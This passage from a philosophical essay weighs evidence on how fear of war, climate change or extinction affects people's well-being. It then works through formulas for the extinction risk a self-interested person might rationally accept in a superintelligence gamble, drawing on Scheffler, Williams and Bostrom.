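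The results for individual countries cast doubt on combining these figures to conclude that the thought of humanity's end is spoiling the lives of nearly half of young people.

| Country | Think humanity is doomed | Feelings about climate change harm daily life | Hesitant to have children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 42% | 66% | 23% |
| United States | 46% | 26% | 36% |
| France | 48% | 35% | 37% |
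| United Kingdom | 51% | 28% | 38% |
| Portugal | 62% | 37% | 37% |
| Philippines | 73% | 74% | 47% |
| India | 74% | 74% | 41% |

Indians and Filipinos scored high on both of the first two measures. But Nigerians were the least likely to think humanity was doomed, and they were still far more likely than the Portuguese to say that their daily lives suffered. Hickman and colleagues note that the effect on daily life tended to be greater in poorer countries where climate change was already doing more damage. A young man whose family might lose its house in the next typhoon has reasons for distress other than human extinction.

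People's answers show a modest link between negative thoughts and harm to daily life. The researchers counted how many of seven negative thoughts each person had, including "humanity is doomed", "the future is frightening" and a threat to the family's security. This count had a correlation of 0.32 with harm to daily life, so it statistically accounts for about a tenth of the variation in harm. Since the count combines fear for humanity with fear for oneself and one's family, the share due to humanity's fate alone is probably smaller. Oddly, people who felt reassured by their governments also reported more harm to daily life (a correlation of 0.21), and this link was about as strong as the one between harm and worry about climate change (0.22). Reassurance is unlikely to harm anyone, so some of these correlations may reflect differences between countries, or some people's tendency to agree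 with survey statements whatever they say.

"Doomed" may also be a looser word than "extinct". It implies no date, and the young people could only answer yes, no or prefer not to say. Even if everyone who was hesitant to have children, or preferred not to say, also thought humanity doomed, nearly a quarter of those who thought it doomed would still not be hesitant. Someone who firmly expected her children to die in a global catastrophe would surely hesitate.

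The young people didn't know the survey's topic before they began, so the most worried shouldn't have been more likely to take part. But they all came from online panels, and the survey didn't measure mental health, so the researchers couldn't tell how badly anyone was affected.

### The end on 21 May

Hardly anyone who fears nuclear war or climate change is certain of extinction. Followers of religious prophecies sometimes come much closer to certainty, and may even expect the end on a particular date. One group expected the world to end on 21 May 2011. In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) offered the group's members choices between money before that day and money after it. For anyone who was sure of the prophecy, a payment after 21 May was worthless, however large. Changing the sums did not change the members' choices, so the researchers concluded that their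 beliefs were extreme and sincere.

So people can believe so firmly that the end is near that they turn down money because of it. But the experiment didn't measure how they felt or whether they still thought their jobs were worth doing. They also expected salvation. A believer who gives up her career on 20 May may think that something far better is about to begin. Scheffler is writing about people who expect no afterlife of their own, so we can't count her calm against his view or her loss of interest in her career in its favour.

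PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* reports that nearly one in three participants in a recent American study believed the world would end within their lifetimes. That many Americans have plainly not abandoned their careers and hobbies, but this does not clearly refute the afterlife conjecture. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims in the study tended to believe that God would bring about the end, and to feel more positive about it than others did. Other participants may have agreed with a statement about the end of the world without thinking much about it before or since.

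Matthew Billet, the study's lead author, says that such beliefs strongly influence how people respond to threats. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* mentions rapidly advancing AI as part of the background. Fear of AI may not affect people as fear of nuclear war did. Someone anxious about AI may be worried about her job as well as extinction, and she may also hope that the same technology will cure her illnesses, whereas people in 1983 had no such hope about nuclear war.

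*Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios* (Levesque, 2016) describes five studies of how people react to news that the end of the world is imminent. People who believed in literal immortality were more accepting of it than people who hoped to live on only symbolically, through what they leave behind. This is roughly what we would expect if, as Altshuler claims, many non-believers rely on later generations to give their lives a kind of continuation. The result bears only indirectly on Scheffler's claim, because a person can find the end of the world harder to accept without thinking her present activities any less worthwhile.

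### Reading that the end is near

Surveys can't easily show whether expecting the end of the world changes people's lives or whether unhappy people are more likely to expect it. An experiment can, by changing what people believe and observing the effects. Kaslon tried this in *An existential function of doomsday*, at Rutgers University, with 202 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks.

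Kaslon's hypothesis was nearly the opposite of Scheffler's. He suspected that believing in an apocalypse could give meaning to people who were dissatisfied with their lives, perhaps by making them part of a larger story. He first measured how cynical participants were and how much they felt their lives lacked meaning. Some then read an article with evidence that the world would end soon, while others read that bookstores would soon disappear. Afterwards they rated how meaningful their lives felt. Kaslon expected the article about the end of the world to raise the ratings of the cynical and dissatisfied participants, but the results did not support this.

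This result is weak evidence because an experiment with about 100 people in each group would usually miss an average difference as small as 0.2 standard deviations. It would be even less likely to detect that some types of people reacted more than others. Reading one article also doesn't convince many people that they are about to die. It could at most remind them of the possibility for a few minutes. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that doomsday comforts unhappy people, but it also doesn't show how they would react if they really believed it was coming.

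Kaslon, Abeyta and Routledge (2019), in *The Existential Function of Apocalyptic Beliefs*, tested the reverse effect, whether a threat to people's sense of meaning changes their belief in an apocalypse. Among 141 undergraduates, the threat made those who already found little meaning in life more inclined to believe that an apocalypse was coming. In a second study, of 206 students, the researchers predicted that the threat would strengthen beliefs about preparing for the collapse of society in cynical students and weaken them in less cynical ones, but they found only the weakening. The first result suggests that some of the link between gloom and expecting an apocalypse in surveys arises because people who find life empty are readier to believe that the end is near.

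### Fear of death or fear for humanity?

Someone who fears a nuclear war or a climate disaster might die in it, so her distress may have little to do with humanity's extinction. To measure how much the prospect of extinction adds to distress, we would compare people who face a risk that everyone will die with people who face an equal risk that only they will die. This applies the same-age comparison to fear.

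A German survey comes fairly close to measuring the effect of expecting extinction, though it wasn't designed to. For *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022) questioned 3,091 adults between 15 and 21 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Using standard questionnaires, they found that 23.1% probably had depression. Greater fear of a nuclear war was associated with 1.22 times the odds of depression, and greater fear of a conventional war with 1.25 times the odds.

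A conventional war could kill a person in Hamburg, but it would not end humanity. If the prospect of everyone dying added much to people's distress, we might expect fear of nuclear war to be more strongly linked with depression than fear of conventional war. The two figures are almost the same, and given the margins of error (1.12 to 1.33 and 1.14 to 1.37) neither is clearly larger. This is some evidence that people were mainly afraid for themselves and their families. The evidence isn't strong, because many of the same people probably feared both kinds of war, and a person can fear a nuclear attack on one city without expecting human extinction.

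*Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* found a similar connection between fear and depression among Czech university students. Nearly a quarter had started to prepare for a nuclear accident, for example by finding the nearest shelter or stockpiling food, both of which people do to save their own lives.

None of these studies asked people what they would still want to do in the doomsday or infertility scenario. Researchers could easily describe the infertile world to one group, a future in which everyone dies in twenty years to another, and an ordinary future to a third, then ask each group how worthwhile their present work, friendships and hobbies seemed. Since nobody dies early in the infertile world, fear of an early death would not affect the first group's answers, though they would still be guesses about an imaginary situation.

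### How large is the effect?

The German figures allow a rough calculation. If 23.1% of people probably have depression, multiplying the odds of depression by 1.22 raises the share to about 26.8%, or nearly four more people in every hundred. If we assume, for illustration, that a year with depression is worth half as much as a year without it, the average loss is just under 2% of each year, or about a week. For the woman of 40, losing 2% a year until she is 82 would add up to about ten months of life. The loss would be uneven, because the four extra people with depression would each lose half of every year they were ill and most of the others would lose nothing.

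Even this estimate may overstate the harm from fear of *extinction*, because the fear may not cause all of the correlation, and part of the fear is for people's own lives. But the estimate also omits harms other than depression, such as being less happy or giving up a cherished plan.

Being certain of extinction could be far worse. Suppose the woman now thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity will end soon after her death, and this belief makes each year 2% less valuable to her. If the loss rose in proportion to the probability, certainty would make each year 20% less valuable, the equivalent of losing more than eight years in total. But there is no particular reason to think the loss is proportional. People who are sure of the end can no longer hope to prevent it, which might make them far more than ten times as miserable as a small worry would. They also can't put it out of their minds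 the way American teenagers apparently did.

People might instead adapt to the expectation of extinction and suffer less, as they often do after learning that they have a permanent disability. The Finnish adolescents who had been most afraid were still more likely to be ill five years later, so we can't assume that everybody adapts. But they were living with a threat that came and went with the news. A person who had known for thirty years that she belonged to the last generation might have got used to it, or might have found it harder each year as the schools closed.

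## How large must the loss of meaning be to defeat the gamble?

Expecting extinction can make a person's life worse, and on some theories of well-being, an extinction she never expects can too. Both losses lower the maximum risk a selfish person should accept, but how much depends mostly on the size of the prize.

### Adding the extra loss

In the basic formula, death counts as 0, the person's remaining life if she refuses the gamble counts as 1, and success counts as k. Let d be the extra loss, in the same units, from dying with everyone else rather than dying an ordinary death. For someone with 40 years left, a d of 0.5 means that dying with everyone else is as bad for her as an ordinary death plus the loss of another 20 good years.

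With a risk x of extinction, she has a 1 − x chance of getting k and an x chance of getting −d. She is indifferent when

(1 − x) × k − x × d = 1

k − 1 = x × (k + d)

break-even risk = (k − 1)/(k + d)

| Extra loss (d) | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 50% | 90% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 45% | 88% | 97% |
| 1 | 20% | 33% | 82% | 94% |
| 5 | 8% | 14% | 60% | 85% |
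| 35 | 1% | 3% | 20% | 49% |

An extra loss as large as the prize (d = k) halves the break-even risk. If success would turn 40 years into 60, the extra loss must be worth 60 years to do this. If success would bring 1,400 years, the extra loss must be worth 1,400.

A person should refuse a 10% risk for a prize of 1,400 years only if d exceeds 305, or about 12,200 years of good life. For a prize of 20 extra years, d has to exceed 3.5, or 140 years. That is still a lot, so the loss of meaning can't easily rule out a 10% risk even when the prize is modest. At a 25% risk for the same 20 years, d has to exceed only 0.5.

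The extra losses in earlier examples were much smaller than any of these. The medical researcher's cure was worth three years to someone with 15 left, so d was 0.2. For the engineer with the nuclear waste store, d was about 0.07. Losses of this size lower the break-even risk by a few percentage points if the prize is modest and by less than one percentage point if it is 1,400 years.

### A death without warning

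The afterlife conjecture predicts how people would react if they knew extinction was coming, so even if it is correct, it could add nothing to d for a woman who dies in her sleep in a sudden extinction.

If people know in advance that they are going to die, their despair counts against the gamble only if it makes their remaining years worse than nothing. Suppose everyone learns five years in advance that an AI is going to kill them and that they can't prevent it. Compared with dying alone and unsuspecting in five years' time, the woman loses whatever despair takes out of those years. But in the formula, a failed gamble kills her at once. If despair made the five years worthless, she would be exactly as badly off as in the formula, and if she enjoyed any of them, she would be better off.

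A sudden extinction is worse for her than an ordinary death only if later events affect the value of what she has done and that value affects her well-being.

Scheffler says that anyone who values something acquires a stake in how it fares, and so gives "hostages to fortune". He explains this stake by pointing out that the person will have reasons to act on behalf of what she values, and that her emotions will depend on how it does. If the woman values her school or her garden, she has such a stake in it, but these reasons and emotions end when she dies. Having the stake therefore doesn't show that she loses something when extinction destroys what she values, so it doesn't show that d is positive.

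Suppose we nevertheless accept the most extreme view, that extinction would cancel the value of everything a person had ever done. This still puts a limit on d. The woman's future years are already part of what she loses by dying, so extinction can cancel only the years she has lived, and there are only 40 of them. If past and future years count equally, the formula becomes

break-even risk = years gained by success/(years left after success + years already lived)

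The table compares this with the break-even risk when d is 0.

| Person | d if extinction cancels the whole past | Success adds 20 years | Success brings 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student of 20 | 0.3 | 20% instead of 24% | 94% instead of 96% |
| Woman of 40 | 1.0 | 20% instead of 32% | 94% instead of 97% |
| Man of 80 | 10 | 19% instead of 71% | 94% instead of 99% |

With the large prize, even a total loss of meaning leaves all three willing to accept a 94% risk. With the small prize, the loss of meaning matters most to the man of 80. He was by far the most willing to gamble because he had so little future to lose, but he has a long past, and on this view he is risking its meaning too.

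Few people would go this far. Scheffler himself expects friendship and relief from pain to still matter without a human future. The realistic figure in each cell therefore lies between the two given, probably nearer the higher one.

d could be larger in two cases. Someone may have made her past worse than nothing for the sake of the future, for example by spending thirty miserable years on research that only later generations could use. Or her well-being may depend on all her desires, including those that aren't about her own life. If she wants humanity to survive a thousand times more than she wants to live out her own years, and this desire counts in full, d could be 1,000. She would then refuse a 4% risk even for 1,400 years. But a theory with this result also implies that Parfit is better off if the stranger on the train succeeds.

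### Living under the threat

A person may also suffer because she knows that the gamble is coming. Let c be this cost, again as a share of her remaining life. Unlike d, she pays it even if the gamble succeeds:

(1 − x) × k − x × d − c = 1

break-even risk = (k − 1 − c)/(k + d)

For example, someone with 40 years left might spend ten of them waiting for the launch, and anxiety might make each of those years 20% worse. She loses the equivalent of two years out of 40, so c is 0.05. If success adds 20 years and d is 0, her break-even risk falls from 33% to 30%. If success brings 1,400 years, the break-even risk falls by about a seventh of a percentage point. The rough estimate from the German survey, a loss of just under 2% a year, would make c about a tenth as large.

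If the gain from success is modest, a large c could rule out the gamble completely. If success added only 20 years' worth of well-being and worry took away 20, she shouldn't accept any risk.

However, c includes only the worry that she would avoid by refusing. If she declines to support a launch and other people go ahead anyway, she worries just as much. Waiting for safer AI could even increase c, since she might spend a ten-year wait in fear. And c could be negative for an ill person who gets more comfort from the chance of a cure than distress from the danger.

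### Are many centuries worth having?

Scheffler's views affect k as well as d. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues in the third chapter of his book that we need death too. He thinks we conceive of a life as having "a beginning, a middle, and an end", and that we value things like love, achievement and humour because of their role in lives of this shape. He still considers the fear of death reasonable. He finds it "strange and unsettling" that we need to die, and need other people to go on living, to be confident that anything matters. If he is right, a life of many centuries may be worth much less than we would expect from its length.

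He agrees here with the philosopher Bernard Williams, whose 1973 article on the tedium of immortality started the modern debate. Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek. Its heroine drinks an elixir that stops her ageing at 42. After 300 years everything bores her, and she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams thought this was more than bad luck. A person who wants dinner wants it only on the assumption that she will be alive to eat it. But if she wants to finish a novel or bring up a child, the desire gives her a reason to stay alive. Williams called desires like these categorical. He argued that if the woman's character stays the same, she will eventually run out of them. If her character keeps changing so that she always has new ones, it isn't clear why she should look forward to that future now.

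John Martin Fischer, whom Altshuler names as the most visible critic of this view, replied that some pleasures are repeatable. Climbing a mountain to prove you can may be satisfying only once, but people go back to music, good food and sex as long as they leave enough time in between. Fischer also thought Williams demanded more of an immortal life than of an ordinary one, since most people have boring months and don't conclude that they would be better off dead.

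Others have questioned whether value depends on a limited lifespan. Altshuler reports Luca Ferrero's view that our projects need scarce opportunities, not scarce time. A woman who lives for a thousand years still can't attend her daughter's wedding and a friend's funeral on the same afternoon. Altshuler adds that even if immortality would destroy our present projects, immortals might have others that we can't imagine. Tsuruta also concludes, in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered*, that an immortal life can be desirable. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) proposes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims, which seems fair because nobody has lived much beyond 120.

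Even people who won the gamble would eventually die, though, after an average of 1,400 years on Bostrom's estimate. Scheffler could reply that a life can lack the right shape even if it ends. With a constant death rate, a woman of 900 could expect as many more years as she did at 40, so her life would have no natural middle or old age. She might create her own stages by changing careers every century, but they would be more like a series of lives than like the stages of ours.

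Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, applies Williams's argument to radical life extension. On this reading, we have no good reason to want a greatly extended life, because we would eventually become indifferent to the world and to ourselves, and it would be better to die before that happened. Gorman defends the weaker conclusion that a few people with special psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

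That would be a strong objection if the winner had to go on living. But a person kept young by a treatment could still die, and Čapek's heroine could stop taking the elixir. If the woman gets bored at 340, she has still had 300 years, far more than the 42 she would have had by refusing. So if Williams is right, winning is worth less but is still better than refusing, unless boredom grows so slowly that people put up with centuries of it.

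The table applies to someone with 40 years left. It assumes that years after a certain point add nothing and allows for the chance of dying before then.

| Years worth having after success | k | Break-even risk if d = 0 | Break-even risk if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 35 | 97% | 94% |
| The first 300 | 6.8 | 85% | 74% |
| The first 100 | 2.4 | 59% | 41% |

An extra loss of 1 subtracts three percentage points in the top row and 17 in the bottom row. Scheffler's two claims therefore support each other. His claim that our activities need a human future only slightly weakens the case for a gamble for 1,400 good years, but it weakens it much more if, as he also believes, mortals can't make good use of that much time.

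### Would AI successors be enough?

An AI catastrophe might leave a civilisation of AIs behind. Some writers on AI safety conclude that human extinction would then be more like one generation replacing another than the end of everything, though they agree that it would be a disaster for the people killed. Critics answer that AIs would probably not care about what we care about. This debate is mainly about how much good the universe would contain. A self-interested person has to ask the narrower question of whether AIs could carry on what *she* cares about.

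Scheffler thinks the consolation we could take in a new species would depend partly on how its history was related to ours. AIs built by human engineers and trained on human writing would be much more closely connected to us than a species that suddenly appeared as we died out, though most people would probably still not feel at home among them. Scheffler thinks we want our successors to be human as well as to share our values. If only shared values mattered, nonhuman persons who had them might do just as well as people, and people without them would be no help.

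Altshuler argues that we should care about more than the *human* future. He thinks that if humanity were dying out, the survival of other species would offer "the next best thing to an afterlife", although a rhino could never recognise the traces we left. He doesn't discuss AI here, but AIs could read the woman's novel and know who wrote it, so by his own standard they should count for more than rhinos, at least if they had experiences.

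How much of the extra loss, d, the AIs would make up for also depends on the person's work. They could build on a mathematician's theorems, perhaps better than people could, but they would have no use for a cancer cure. If they made up for half of an extra loss of 1, d would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the break-even risk for a gamble with a k of 1.5 would rise from 20% to 25%.

On the other hand, people could survive and still lose most of what the critics of the gamble want to protect. In one of the demoralising futures in Johnston's Boston Review article, human beings are pacified food for hungry aliens. People whom AIs kept comfortable but idle would be much better off, but they might not keep up our sciences or traditions, or have any say in what came next. If the woman lived to 82 in such a world, she would keep her remaining life, worth 1, but lose some or all of d. This would be much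 better than death if her d were 0.2, but it could be as bad as an ordinary death tonight if her d were 1.

A *successful* launch can also make a person's work pointless. If superintelligence cures the researcher's disease next year, her 35 years of work will not have helped anybody. If she wanted the cure to come from her own work, she loses three years' worth of well-being, just as she would in an extinction. For a gamble that adds 20 years to her remaining 15, her break-even risk is 57% if we ignore this loss, 53% if we count it only in extinction, and 49% if we count it either way. The same might be true of many scientists and some artists, so someone who thinks that meaning depends on contributing to human history should consider how a successful launch would affect that meaning.

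### If humanity might end anyway

Bostrom points out that we would still face some risk of extinction if we refused the gamble and did without superintelligence. He expects this risk to grow as other powerful technologies appear, and he thinks superintelligence might help people avoid wars and defend themselves against new biological weapons.

Let p be the probability that, if she refuses, humanity will end after the woman's own death but too soon for what she cares about. Refusing is then worth 1 − p × d. If success would remove this danger,

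break-even risk = (k − 1 + p × d)/(k + d)

When k is 1.5 and d is 1, the break-even risk is 20% if p is zero, 32% if p is 30%, and 40% if p is 50%. As d grows, the break-even risk approaches p. A woman who cared enormously about humanity's future and hardly at all about her own extra years would therefore accept the gamble only if it made humanity safer. If p is higher than the break-even risk with no extra loss (33% here), caring about humanity's future makes her more willing to gamble.

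A success might also leave the danger as it was. In that case, d simply counts for less, because there was always a chance of losing it:

break-even risk = (k − 1)/(k + (1 − p) × d)

With a p of 30%, this gives 23%, not much more than the original 20%.

Since humanity will die out eventually, p is 100% over a long enough period. The philosopher James Lenman, whom Scheffler cites, argues that the timing therefore makes no difference from an impersonal point of view, but that each generation has its own reasons to want extinction to happen later. For a self-interested person, p should include only dangers that would arrive soon enough to spoil her projects. If the yearly extinction risk is 0.01%, p is about 63% for an archivist who wants her letters to have readers for the next ten thousand years, so a safe superintelligence might be her best hope. For the medical researcher, who needs only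 another 20 years for her cure, the same yearly risk makes p about 0.2%, so almost all of her extra loss still counts against the gamble.
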